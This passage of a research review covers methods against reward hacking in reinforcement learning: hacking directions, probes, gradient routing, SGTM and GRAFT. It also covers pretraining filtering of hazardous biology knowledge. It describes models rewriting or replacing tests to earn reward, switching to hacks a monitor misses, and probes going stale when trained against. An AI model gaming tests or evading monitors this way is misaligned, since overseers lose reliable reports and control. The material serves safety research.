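The subspace may also be wrong for reinforcement learning, because TDGA takes it from supervised training steps. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) finds that supervised fine-tuning tends to change the weights that matter most to a matrix's leading singular directions, while reinforcement learning avoids them. If the two kinds of training move the model in different directions, TDGA would remove much of the honest gradient along with the hacking gradient. Accuracy could still fall only modestly. *Evaluating Parameter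 Efficient Methods for RLVR* (2025) reports accuracy of 44.9% for training all the parameters, 42.5% for LoRA and 41.8% for a method that trains only 0.0035% of the parameters.

### A hacking direction from contrasting pairs

An independent researcher tried the opposite approach in 2026, looking for a direction that represents hacking. The experiment used the LeetCode environment from Wong and colleagues' work and about 20 pairs of solutions, one honest and one that cheats. The hacking direction is the average difference between the model's activations, or its gradients, on the two:

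v = mean(h_hack − h_clean)

The plan was to use v for gradient routing rather than subtract it. Gradient routing confines flagged gradients to parameters that the developer later deletes. This still tests whether v is good enough for projection. If honest and hacking gradients have similar dot products with v, subtracting v will remove similar amounts from each.

In the first results, the final model never hacked in the test with routing, compared with 32% of the time without it. To save computing time, the researcher had added four ready-made hacks to each batch of about 32 samples for the first 30 steps. As a control, the researcher then replaced v with a direction from an unrelated contrast, vampires against werewolves, which also reduced hacking to zero. A random direction reduced it to 9%.

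The placebo worked because all the ready-made samples were hacks and nearly all the model's own samples were not. Any direction that separated ready-made text from the model's own text could therefore also be used to identify the hacks. With a matching set of ready-made honest solutions, a sample's source would not have shown whether it was a hack.

In the corrected setting, the model wrote every sample itself. The researcher scored each direction with F₀.₅, a version of F1 that gives precision more weight than recall:

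F₀.₅ = 1.25 × precision × recall / (0.25 × precision + recall)

Precision matters most because routing can tolerate many missed hacks, though the researcher notes that nobody has tested how it copes with false alarms.

| Source of the direction | Activations between layers | Weight gradients | Adapter outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten pairs | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Pairs the model wrote | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
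| Vampires and werewolves | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| True labels | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.30 |

No direction built without labels from the model's own attempts scored above 0.5. On the weight gradients, which matter most for projection, the best of these directions beat the placebo by only 0.07. Even the direction built from true labels reached just 0.57.

The researcher then dropped the classifier and trained two LoRA adapters together, starting one along the hacking direction and the other along its opposite. The researcher hoped the first would absorb the hacking, so that deleting it would leave an honest model. With both adapters in place, the model hacked at a rate of 0.529. Deleting the first reduced this to 0.195, a drop of 63%, and the model still solved 17% of problems.

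It is unclear how much of the drop depends on the direction. With the signs reversed, the final model hacked at a rate of 0.22 and solved 15% of problems, both only slightly worse than with the original signs. Much of the improvement may therefore come from deleting half of what the model learned, regardless of which half. The runs were also short, at 30 steps.

### Concept directions that separate hacks

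Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, used a similar method and got a much better result. They wrote 80 pairs of sentences about taking shortcuts, none of them about code. In one pair, a support worker either closes tickets without fixing the problem or fixes it properly. They used 60 pairs to compute a "shortcut" direction and the other 20 to check it. They then trained Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B on LeetCode problems and allowed the models to rewrite the tests. The direction separated hacks from other attempts with an AUC of 97.0%, while directions for verbosity, formality and code style scored 51% to 57%.

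AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen hack scores higher than a randomly chosen non-hack, so guessing gives 50%. Unlike F₀.₅, it doesn't depend on how common hacks are, so a direction with a high AUC can still have a low F₀.₅ when hacks are rare. Suppose the scores of hacks and non-hacks follow bell curves of equal width, with an AUC of 97%, and the threshold flags 5% of non-hacks. F₀.₅ is then 0.92 if half the attempts are hacks, but 0.17 if only 1% are.

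The experiments also drew on different stages of training. Wu and Tang scored attempts throughout training, and most of their hacks came from a late stage, when the models had converged on replacing the tests with simple print statements. The contrasting-pairs experiment used the first checkpoint at which the model had both hacked and solved a problem. A developer needs the direction at that early stage, before hacking becomes dominant.

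Wu and Tang used their direction to change rewards rather than gradients, in a method they call advantage modification. Each rollout gets a score zᵢ for how far its activations lie along the shortcut direction compared with the rest of its group. (The paper describes taking these activations from the end of the prompt, but they would then be identical for the whole group, so it presumably means the end of the rollout.) When zᵢ is positive, the reward becomes

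rᵢ′ = rᵢ × (1 − α × sigmoid(zᵢ))

and GRPO then computes the advantages as usual. Wu and Tang describe this as a discount, but with their setting of α = 2 it is a penalty. The sigmoid of a positive number is more than 0.5, so the factor is always negative. A successful hack with zᵢ = 1 goes from a reward of 3.5 to −1.6. With α = 1 it would still earn 0.94, more than the 0.5 for a failed attempt that compiles. This probably explains why the hack rate fell from 84.0% to 24.9% when they raised α from 1 to 2.

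| Training of Phi-4-mini | Hack rate | LeetCode problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Loophole, no intervention | 99.9% | 1.2% |
| Direction removed from activations while generating rollouts | 72.3% | 6.1% |
| Penalty from a language model judge | 31.6% | 8.1% |
| Advantage modification | 24.9% | 12.0% |
| No loophole | 2.5% | 15.2% |

Advantage modification kept 79% of the score that training without the loophole achieved, but a quarter of answers were still hacks. Because zᵢ is relative to the group, about half the answers in an all-hack group would keep their full reward, which may explain some of the remaining hacks. Removing the same direction from the activations, the method in the table most similar to projection, did much worse. Wu and Tang suggest that the model's parameters could still change to get around the removal.

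Their paper also has direct evidence on the effect of removing honest successes. They limited how many correct rollouts could contribute to each update, from 50 down to 10 out of 256. The lower the limit, the sooner both models started hacking. A monitor that wrongly discards correct solutions could have the same effect.

### Gradient fingerprints

Projection acts on gradients, so it would help to know whether the gradients of hacks and honest solutions differ at all. Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, tested this with a method called GRIFT:

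1. Attach LoRA adapters to the five layers that change the model's representations most, and compute the gradient of the ordinary text loss on one response.
2. Compress this gradient to 1,024 numbers with a random matrix, and scale it to length one.
3. Sort the results for many responses into two clusters.
4. Have a strong language model read the 16 responses nearest the center of each cluster and decide which cluster contains the hacks.

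On the disguised-answer problems, GRIFT's F1 score was 0.77 at step 5 of training and 0.76 at step 10. Clustering the model's activations instead gave 0.65 and 0.66. By step 20, when about 92% of responses were hacks, GRIFT's score had fallen to 0.16, because the clustering algorithm tends to divide samples into groups of similar size. A monitor like this would therefore be useful only early in training.

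A supervised linear classifier on the activations scored only about 0.49, and Wang, Pham and colleagues conclude that a linear classifier cannot detect the hacking. But clustering the same activations scored higher without labels, and the boundary between two cluster centers is also linear, so the classifier may have been a poor fit.

The difference between the centers of GRIFT's two clusters is a possible direction for projection. Nobody has reported subtracting it from the gradient during reinforcement learning. Recomputing it might also take too long, since the paper reports a running time of 2.8 minutes per response on one task.

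| | Contrasting pairs | Wu and Tang | GRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of hack | Rewriting the tests | Rewriting the tests | Copying a disguised answer |
| What it measures | Activations and gradients | Activations | Gradients |
| Information about hacks | Example solutions | Sentences unrelated to code | A judge's view of 32 responses |
| Stage of training | First hacks | Whole run | Before hacks dominate |
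| Metric | F₀.₅ | AUC | F1 |
| Result | 0.45 at best | 97.0% | 0.77 at best |

The results conflict less than they appear to. GRIFT uses the model's own responses to identify which cluster is which, so the fairest comparison is with the true-label direction in the contrasting-pairs experiment, which scored 0.57 on gradients. Most of the disagreement is between the two studies of test rewriting, which differ in metric, model and stage of training. Resolving it would require reporting both metrics at the same checkpoints, along with the share of hacks.

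The GRIFT paper also reports the closest test to the filtering baseline that Deng and colleagues left out, since it uses the same model, training problems and loophole. Wang, Pham and colleagues stopped reinforcement learning at step 10, sampled new responses, discarded those that GRIFT flagged and fine-tuned the model on the correct ones that remained. True accuracy rose from 30.5% to 37.1%, compared with 32.0% after fine-tuning on randomly chosen correct responses. The filtered result is 77% of the 48.4% reached by training without the loophole, while continuing with the loophole gave 5.7%. We can't compare these figures with TDGA's true reward of 0.51 to 0.53, because the GRIFT tests use a smaller set of problems and count an answer only if the model also gets it right when the hint is wrong.

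### Impure and shifting directions

A direction that detects hacking well may still be a bad one to remove. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) computed one direction for when a coding agent decides to hack and another for when it declines, and found a cosine similarity of 0.35 between them. They suggest that both contain something like "about to finish the task", since both kinds of decision usually come just before the agent acts. Removing the raw hacking direction would therefore also remove part of what the model uses to decline. They subtract one direction from the other to cancel the shared part, and the resulting direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.57 with the original hacking direction. They use it to adjust the trained model's activations and deliberately avoid training against it.

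Training can also make a good direction outdated. Wong and colleagues trained a probe on hacks from three earlier runs in the same environment and used it for penalties. When they repeated those three runs with the same data order, the model never learned to hack and the probe's scores did not drift. In seven runs with a new data order, the probe still suppressed hacking, but its scores for the same text fell by an average of 0.32. A direction can therefore be specific to one training run, even when the model, task and loophole stay the same.

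Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, had more success with a monitor built before any hacking appeared. They had another model write examples of hacking, of honest solutions, and of reasoning in which a model considers a hack and rejects it. They ran these texts through GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, and trained monitors on its activations. Even a simple linear probe, when used to lower rewards, kept hacking near zero for 720 steps in all three runs. The examples of rejected hacks may have helped by teaching the probe to distinguish thinking about a hack from committing to it. The setting was also easier than LeetCode, since the prompt describes the loopholes and forbids using them, and the model reasons in text before answering.

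When the monitor's score was added directly to the loss, so that gradients passed through the monitor into the model, known hacks no longer triggered the alarm by step 720. When the score was used only to adjust rewards, the main monitor still caught nearly all of those hacks. Like the direct penalty, projection would use the monitor's direction inside the gradient, but it would not reward a lower score. Whether that is enough to keep the direction valid is untested.

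## Filtering and gradient masking in pretraining

Gradient masking doesn't require a direction for the unwanted behavior, which is hard to estimate and can become outdated during training. Instead, the developer picks a set of removable parameters before training, lets flagged data change only those parameters, and deletes those parameters afterward. Researchers have developed the method mainly for pretraining, where the usual aim is to keep a model from learning a subject, such as how to make biological weapons.

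### Projection onto fixed parameters

Masking is a simple case of gradient projection. Let M be a list with a 1 for every removable parameter and a 0 for every other one. The gradient of a flagged sample becomes

g′ = M ⊙ g

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries. If only the last two of four parameters are removable, a gradient of (2, 3, 1, 4) becomes (0, 0, 1, 4). Adam scales each parameter separately, so it can't turn this gradient back toward the protected parameters, as it can with the slanted directions that GRASP uses. Momentum from earlier batches could still move them, unless the developer skips their step altogether.

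The mask sends everything the model learns from a flagged sample, useful or harmful, to the removable parameters, which the developer later deletes. The final model therefore gains as little from a correctly flagged sample as it would under filtering. If a monitor flagged every sample, as it should with the insecure-code dataset, the protected parameters would not train at all. Masking can do better than filtering only because of the bad samples that the monitor misses.

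### Gradient routing

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) introduced the general method. Backpropagation computes gradients by working backward through a network from the loss to the earliest layers. Gradient routing multiplies the gradient on each connection by a factor that depends on the sample, where 1 leaves the gradient unchanged and 0 blocks it. The model still uses all its parameters to make predictions.

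To remove knowledge, they use a procedure called Expand, Route, Ablate:

1. Add extra neurons to some of the layers.
2. Train the model from scratch. On selected tokens in flagged texts, lower the learning rate of the original neurons in those layers, sometimes below zero, so that the extra neurons do most of the learning.
3. Delete the extra neurons, then fine-tune briefly on clean text to repair the damage.

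One test of gradient routing used a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. The unwanted stories were those that mentioned forests, trees or woodland, about 20% of the total. To imitate a weak monitor, the researchers labeled only some of these and treated the rest as clean. Whenever labels were missing, routing removed more of the unwanted knowledge than filtering did, even after retraining on 64 forest stories. With complete labels, filtering resisted retraining best. Routing also made the model worse at the other stories, and the harm grew with the amount of data routed.

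In a rougher test, on a model with 0.7 billion parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 tokens, such as "virus" and "DNA", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting these neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on texts about hazardous biology and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the immediate damage was not specific to biology. They then fine-tuned the model on web text and retrained it on two of the biology texts. Afterwards, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on biology, compared with 0.03 on web text. Excluding the 20 routed tokens from the loss calculation barely changed the biology figure (0.17), so the deletion had impaired more than the model's ability to predict those tokens.

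### Absorption

The neurons had evidently also learned from text that wasn't routed to them. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption and propose a three-step explanation. Routing the labeled data creates features in the removable region that are useful for the whole subject. Those features then help the model predict unlabeled text on the same subject. This reduces the prediction errors on that text, so the rest of the network doesn't learn the same features again.

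If the model gives the correct next token a probability of p, the derivative of the loss with respect to that token's score is p − 1. Suppose the protected parameters alone would give the token a probability of 0.1, so the derivative would be −0.9. If the removable neurons raise the probability to 0.8, the derivative is only −0.2, and the gradient that reaches the protected parameters shrinks accordingly.

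For this to work, the removable neurons must be active when the model reads unlabeled text. In DEMix, an older design, each subject has its own module and only one module per layer is active at a time. Unlabeled forest stories went through the general module, which had to learn them, so deleting the forest module was useful only if every forest story had a label.

### Selective gradient masking, step by step

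Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking, or SGTM. In each layer they set aside 64 neurons, out of 2,048 or 4,096, and one of the 32 attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens. They divide the training data into three groups and handle each differently:

| Training data | Prediction | Parameters that the update changes |
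|---|---|---|
| Confidently flagged | All parameters active | Removable ones only |
| Uncertain or unlabeled | All parameters active | All |
| Confidently clean | Removable parameters set to zero | Protected ones only |

After training, the removable parameters are permanently set to zero. Training on the clean group prepares the model for this by getting the protected parameters to work alone. The uncertain group is where absorption can happen.

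The original version of gradient routing blocks gradients partway through backpropagation, which alters the gradients of earlier layers, and it also leaves some layers open to flagged data. SGTM first computes every gradient normally, then zeroes the ones that belong to protected parameters. This difference matters a lot. In a test on Wikipedia, the original version finished training with losses similar to those an ordinary filtered model had reached after only 20% of its own training.

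*Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) provides separate evidence that SGTM changes how a model organizes knowledge. Using SGTM to confine a subject to some of the parameters also made the model's representations of that subject more distinct from its other representations. Varying the share of training steps that used SGTM produced models with different degrees of separation.

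### Missed bad data and lost good data

A filter can catch more of the bad documents only by also discarding more of the good ones that resemble them. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier for hazardous biology that had 44% precision at 98% recall, meaning it caught 98% of the hazardous documents but discarded 56 harmless documents for every 44 hazardous ones.

One test of how SGTM handles missed data used a 64-million-parameter model trained on 1.2 billion tokens of children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted knowledge. A chosen share of the Spanish stories was left unlabeled. Filtering kept those stories in the training data, and even a small share noticeably improved the filtered model's Spanish. The SGTM model's Spanish improved much more slowly. When the monitor missed 1% of the Spanish, the SGTM model finished nearly as bad at Spanish as a model trained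 with a perfect filter, but its English was only as good as the filtered model's had been 80% of the way through training.

They also measured leakage by finding how much Spanish an ordinary model would have to train on to become as good at it as the SGTM model. In one run, the SGTM model trained on 144 million unlabeled Spanish tokens but learned only as much as an ordinary model would from 965,000, a leakage of 0.7%. Under filtering, this figure is 100% by definition. In the 64-million-parameter model, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% even when up to 40% of the Spanish had no label, and it was higher in smaller models. But Spanish is probably an easy case, because so much of its vocabulary never appears in English.

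Absorption should also be visible in the gradients. Shilov and colleagues switched off all the masks in a trained model and measured the size of each test story's gradient relative to the size of the parameters. Spanish stories produced much larger gradients than English stories in the removable parameters. The two languages produced gradients of similar size in the protected parameters, which is hard to reconcile with such low leakage. They suggest that the gradients' direction matters as well as their size, but they did not test this.

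A final set of runs varied both kinds of labeling error. SGTM removed more Spanish than filtering unless the monitor caught every Spanish story, and its advantage was largest when the monitor caught between 40% and 80% of them. In most of these runs, SGTM models were also worse at English than filtered models, especially when the monitor was good. A developer with an excellent monitor would therefore give up English performance for little extra removal of Spanish.

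### Removing biology from Wikipedia

The second comparison uses the errors of a real classifier. Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. They used Wikipedia's topic classifier to find the biology articles, which made up 3.7% of the tokens. Many other articles contain some biology. A weak filter discarded only the biology articles, while a strict filter also discarded those on medicine, chemistry and the environment. For SGTM, the researchers flagged the biology articles, put 90% of the non-biology articles in the unlabeled group and treated the other 10% as clean.

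SGTM had a higher biology loss than either filter at any given loss on general knowledge, and also at any given loss on the neighboring subjects. Its higher biology loss was therefore not merely the result of being a worse model overall.

To compare the trade-offs, the table shows what share of an ordinary model's training compute would be enough to match each final model, calculated from the paper's compute penalties.

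| Method | Biology (lower is better) | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 5% | 93% | 110% |
| Strict filter | 4% | 33% | 115% |
| SGTM | 1% | 62% | 95% |

The filtered models exceed 100% on general knowledge because they trained for the same number of steps, with more general text in place of the discarded articles. SGTM's compute penalty on general knowledge was about 5%, or 6% by another figure in the paper.

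SGTM removed more biology knowledge than the strict filter and kept nearly twice as much of the neighboring knowledge. The choice between SGTM and the weak filter is less clear, because the weak filter brought biology down to 5% and did much less damage to medicine and chemistry than SGTM did. Whether removing the last four points is worth the extra damage depends on how dangerous the remaining knowledge is. Shilov and colleagues measured only loss, since their small models were too weak for tests of dangerous capabilities.

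They also tested how quickly the knowledge returned by fine-tuning each model on an equal mixture of biology and other text until its biology loss matched that of an unfiltered model. This took 350 steps, or 92 million biology tokens, for both SGTM and the strict filter, and 325 steps for the weak filter. It took 50 steps for RMU, a method that disrupts a finished model's internal representations of the unwanted subject.

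SGTM might have lasted longer only because it was a slightly weaker model. To check this, Shilov and colleagues repeated the test with filtered models stopped early, at the same general loss as SGTM. SGTM then lasted about as long as the weak filter. Its biology loss fell faster at first, which suggests that masking had removed some of the knowledge only superficially.

### The strongest case for filtering

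The best evidence for filtering comes from much larger models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each. They wanted to release open-weight models that nobody could easily turn into an assistant for biological weapons.

Their filter began with a list of suspicious terms that a language model extracted from 24,453 scientific papers on hazardous biology. The strong version discarded every document with at least two of these terms, which came to 8.42% of the pretraining documents. A milder version did the same in pretraining, but in the final stage of training it passed the suspicious documents through a classifier and kept about half of them. Running the whole filter took less than 1% of the training compute.

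The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension. On questions about hazardous biology, they did no better than chance when scoring each answer separately, but somewhat better when shown all the options, perhaps because multiple-choice questions often give away the answer. On the original version of the biology test, always choosing the longest option scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues had removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, but some clues may have remained.

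The removal also lasted. The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of hazardous biology papers, over ten times as much as the best methods that act on a finished model could withstand. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's processing of harmful text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that 10,000 steps is not much for a determined attacker, but they think good data on the subject may be harder to obtain than computing power.

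Filtering cannot stop a model from using information that a user supplies. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models answered hazardous questions well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defenses withstood both fine-tuning and such a passage. Shilov and colleagues expect SGTM to have the same weakness.

When other researchers filtered toxic text out of pretraining data, their models were sometimes easier to manipulate after safety training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small set of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity. That fits Rosser and Lee's finding that most of the OLMo 3 chat model's habits survived the removal of the examples that seemed to teach them.

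Anthropic also reports success with filtering. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. Accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities, measured relative to random guessing, fell by 33%, with no loss of useful capabilities.

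### Filtering single tokens

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens about the unwanted subject instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and biology as a neighboring subject to protect. In one version, loss masking, the model can still use a flagged token as context but gets no gradient from predicting it. The other version, removal, also replaces the token with a placeholder.

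Token-level filtering falls between discarding a sample and editing its gradient. If the goal is to remove medical knowledge, the medical words in a news story contribute nothing to the update, while the rest of the story contributes as usual. Like ordinary filtering, it fails when a single token trains both a useful skill and the unwanted behavior.

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. At the same loss on medical text, models trained with token filtering were better at biology than those trained with document filtering. At the largest size, a model trained without filtering needed 1/7,000 of the compute to match the medical loss of the token-removal model, and about 1/30 to match that of the document-filtered model. The token-filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams. They lost a little ability in biology and none in other subjects.

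Token removal also made the knowledge harder to restore. The 1.8-billion-parameter model needed 13 times as many medical tokens to recover as a model treated with RMU, while the document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as many. Token removal did not make the model harder to control, either. When Rathi and Radford trained models to refuse medical questions, the token-removal model refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary questions. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

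The drawback of filtering individual tokens is that each one needs a label. Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder to label a small set of documents, then trained a classifier that needed less compute on those labels. The classifier still disagreed with the labels on 11% of tokens. When they added random errors, filtering became much less effective, and the first few errors did the most harm. Lowering the threshold for filtering a token compensated for a poor classifier if the model was large enough, but it also made the model worse at everything else.

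The two papers differ on how model size affects filtering. Shilov and colleagues warn that large models may learn from a handful of missed documents. They cite data-poisoning research in which the number of malicious documents needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as models grow. Filters would then have to become steadily more accurate. Rathi and Radford found that filtering with an imperfect classifier became more effective with each increase in model size, up to 1.8 billion parameters. They accept that the trend could reverse in much larger models.

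Nobody seems to have compared token filtering with SGTM directly. The Wikipedia filters discarded whole articles, which may explain part of SGTM's advantage over the strict filter. A token filter might have removed the biology from a medical article and left the rest.

### Modular pretraining and larger models

Unlike filtering, masking also lets the developer keep a copy of the model from before the deletion and offer it to trusted users. SGTM's usual settings are poor for this, because the Wikipedia model before deletion had learned only as much biology as an ordinary model would with 15% of the compute. Looser masking raised this to 70%, and deleting the removable parameters then lowered it to 12%.

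Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, designed gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM) for this purpose. Each sensitive subject gets its own small module in every layer. When the model trains on virology, for example, the virology module is active and learns from every batch, while the general parameters learn from only some of them (half, in the main experiment). This improves performance when the module is present, but it lets some flagged knowledge into the general parameters. On general text, a random module is sometimes active, so that the model works with or without it.

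The main experiment used an 800-million-parameter model, 16 billion tokens of general data and about 40 million tokens for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language. With correct labels, GRAM kept and removed knowledge about as well as filtering did. GRAM needed one training run for all the versions that Roland and colleagues compared, while filtering needed five. A simpler method, which trains a model on filtered data and adds a separate LoRA adapter for each subject, also needed only one run. GRAM outperformed the adapters when several subjects had to be available at once.

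The methods differed more when Roland and colleagues labeled only half the data. With the modules deleted, GRAM predicted text on the unwanted subjects as well as an ordinary model does after 60% of its training. The figure was 85% for both filtering and the adapters. General language skill helps on any text, so 60% doesn't mean the model retained most of the specialist knowledge. In a smaller experiment with children's stories, a model trained without one of the topics still reached 65% on it.

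Roland and colleagues also trained models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Filtering set larger models back further on the removed subjects, and GRAM's results stayed close to filtering's at every size. At 5 billion parameters, GRAM scored oddly high on the subject it was meant to keep, which they attribute to its settings. They ran each of the two largest sizes only once. A more important limitation is that every model in this series had complete labels, so the results show that masking can reproduce the effect of a good filter at 5 billion parameters, but not whether absorption still works at that size.

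Roland and colleagues don't know whether later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning would preserve the separation between modules. Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, calls the results preliminary and says it has not used GRAM in any production model and may never do so.

A reader of a post about the method by Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues asked whether removing knowledge would still help once models can work out the missing parts themselves. The reply was that such a model would first need a lot of virology in its context, which takes compute and gives the developer of a closed model a chance to notice. That argument doesn't help with downloadable models, where nobody is monitoring the input.

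### The argument that routing beats filtering

In an earlier online debate, Nardo (2025), in *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering*, gave three reasons to prefer routing: it tolerates missing labels, one training run can serve users with different permissions, and developers can monitor the removable parameters to see when a model uses dangerous knowledge. The SGTM and GRAM experiments support the first two, at least in small models, while the third is still mostly a proposal. Part of Nardo's evidence on missing labels was the test with 20 routed tokens, but Nardo mistook the loss increases that remained after further training for the direct effect of deleting the neurons.

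In the comments on *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering*, one reader objected that leading companies will choose whichever method reduces performance less, and that this favors filtering. SGTM later reduced the performance penalty to 5% or 6% on general knowledge, which is still a lot for a company that spends heavily on each training run. The reader also noted that *Deep Ignorance* had shown filtered models to be strongly resistant to fine-tuning, and that no similar test existed for routing. The Wikipedia experiment has since tested routing's resistance, though with a model 27 times smaller. The reader thought the main advantage of routing was that it remains feasible when a developer can label only part of the data.

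Another commenter raised a more speculative danger. A model that could tell when its gradients would go to the removable parameters might behave differently at those times to influence how the rest of the network develops. None of the experiments tests for this.

A third commenter doubted that the knowledge would stay in the removable parameters, since gradients flowing back through them could teach the same things to earlier layers. The commenter put the chance of significant leakage at about 63%, then added that they had misread the post and that the relevant experiments already existed. The concern is still reasonable for unlabeled data, because all the parameters learn from it and SGTM blocks this route only for flagged samples. The leakage of 0.5% to 2% in the Spanish experiment includes any knowledge that reached other parameters this way, but the largest model in that experiment had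 only 64 million parameters.

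## GRAFT: sending flagged gradients to removable parameters

Developers can also use gradient masking against reward hacking, where the model itself produces the unwanted samples during training. In October 2026, Ward and colleagues introduced GRAFT (gradient routing adapter fine-tuning) for this purpose. When a monitor flags a rollout, the rollout's gradient updates only a small set of extra parameters, which the developer deletes after training. Flagging doesn't change the rollout's reward, so training doesn't reward the model for avoiding detection.

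Roland and colleagues left open whether a separation created in pretraining would survive later reinforcement learning. GRAFT avoids this question because it adds the removable parameters after pretraining.

### The two adapters

Every layer of a transformer contains a small network, the MLP, that processes each token separately. GRAFT freezes the original model and places two more small networks beside each MLP. The retain adapter is supposed to learn the task, and the forget adapter is supposed to learn the hacks. For an input x, the three networks together produce

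MLP(x) + g_R(x) + g_F(x)

where g_R and g_F are the outputs of the retain and forget adapters. Both outputs are zero at the start of training. In an 8-billion-parameter model, each adapter has 64 neurons per layer and about 28 million parameters, so the two together add 0.7% to the model's size.

Each training step has five parts:

1. Generate rollouts with both adapters active, and have the monitor check them.
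2. Generate a smaller number of "anchor" rollouts with only the retain adapter active, ideally on tasks that have no loophole.
3. Update both adapters on the unflagged rollouts.
4. Update only the forget adapter on the flagged rollouts, with the gradient doubled.
5. Update only the retain adapter on the anchor rollouts.

The doubling compensates for the mask. An unflagged rollout changes both adapters, but a flagged one changes only half of the trainable parameters, so without the doubling the model would learn detected hacks at about half the speed of undetected ones. The monitor would then work like a hidden penalty and push the model toward hacks the monitor misses. Adam's scaling could cancel the doubling, so Ward and colleagues compute that scaling from the gradients without masking or doubling.

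They also tried LoRA adapters, which separated the behaviors less well. Two LoRA adapters both add a correction to the same weight matrix. In the extreme case where each correction could be any matrix, every unflagged rollout would give both adapters the same gradient, so both would learn the same things from it. Adapters with their own neurons don't have this problem.

### A baseline without the flagged rollouts

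GRAFT also changes the GRPO advantage. Hacks usually earn high rewards, so they raise the mean reward of their group. If they counted toward the mean but the retain adapter never trained on them, the rollouts it does train on would have negative advantages on average. Ward and colleagues found that this made the final model less stable. They therefore use the mean of the unflagged rollouts only, together with the standard deviation of the whole group:

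Âᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of unflagged rewards) / std(all rewards)

If the monitor catches the hack in the LeetCode group with 14 failures, one correct answer and one hack, the correct answer's advantage is 2.82 and each failure's is −0.20, so these fifteen advantages add up to zero. The hack's advantage is also 2.82, but only the forget adapter trains on the hack.

If the developer filtered out the hack instead, the advantages would be 3.74 and −0.27, the same two numbers multiplied by 1.33. Within a group, the retain adapter therefore weights the honest rollouts in the same proportions as it would under filtering. Unlike filtering, GRAFT keeps the forget adapter active when the model generates rollouts and when training computes the loss, and it lets the model keep hacking without losing reward.

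### Countdown-Code

The main experiment trains Qwen3-8B in the environment from *Countdown-Code*. The model must combine a few given numbers into an expression that equals a target. It returns one file with its answer and another with the test, and earns the reward if the answer passes the test, so it can hack by editing either file. The monitor catches every hack of one kind and no others. Before reinforcement learning, the model hacked in 4.7% of attempts, and the monitor could detect fewer than half of these hacks (2.0% of attempts).

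Without intervention, the model learned to hack in most attempts, and two of three training runs collapsed. A penalty on flagged rollouts eliminated the kind of hack the monitor could detect, but the model then used another kind in about 26% of attempts. The monitor missed these, so a developer who relied on it would conclude that the model never hacked. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference.

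With GRAFT, the model hacked in up to 38% of attempts while both adapters were active. After Ward and colleagues deleted the forget adapter, the rate was 1.6%, averaged over eight runs, which is lower than before training. The model's score on a version of the task with no opportunity to hack rose from 60.2% to 79.2%. (The paper's text gives a gain of roughly 16 points, which does not match the 19 points in its table.)

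Some of this improvement might come from deleting parameters, whatever they contain. The contrasting-pairs experiment, *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?*, had this problem, since it reduced hacking almost as much when the two adapters' starting positions were swapped. Ward and colleagues checked for this by training both adapters on every rollout and then deleting one. The task score was as high as with GRAFT, but the model still hacked in about 22% of attempts. The masking therefore accounts for the drop from 22% to 1.6%.

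The anchor rollouts mattered less here. There were 64 of them for every 1,024 ordinary rollouts, and they came from LeetCode problems without a loophole. Leaving them out made no significant difference, with GRAFT reaching a task score of 77.8% and a hack rate of 0.4%. Training on the LeetCode problems alone did not teach the model to hack, but it improved the Countdown score only slightly.

The experiment did not include filtering, so we don't know whether discarding the flagged rollouts would have worked as well. Filtering at an earlier stage might also have prevented the problem. Before reinforcement learning, Ward and colleagues fine-tuned the model to make it explore hacks more consistently. They used the original Countdown-Code data, about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini, of which about 1.2% were hacks. According to *Countdown-Code*, Qwen3-8B did not learn to hack in this environment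 without that fine-tuning. It also reports that removing the hacks from the fine-tuning data of another model, Qwen2.5-7B, kept hacking near zero throughout reinforcement learning. That model's true solve rate reached about 78%, the highest of any intervention in the paper. Such filtering requires a reliable check of every solution, which is easy for arithmetic but takes a lot of work for most real tasks.

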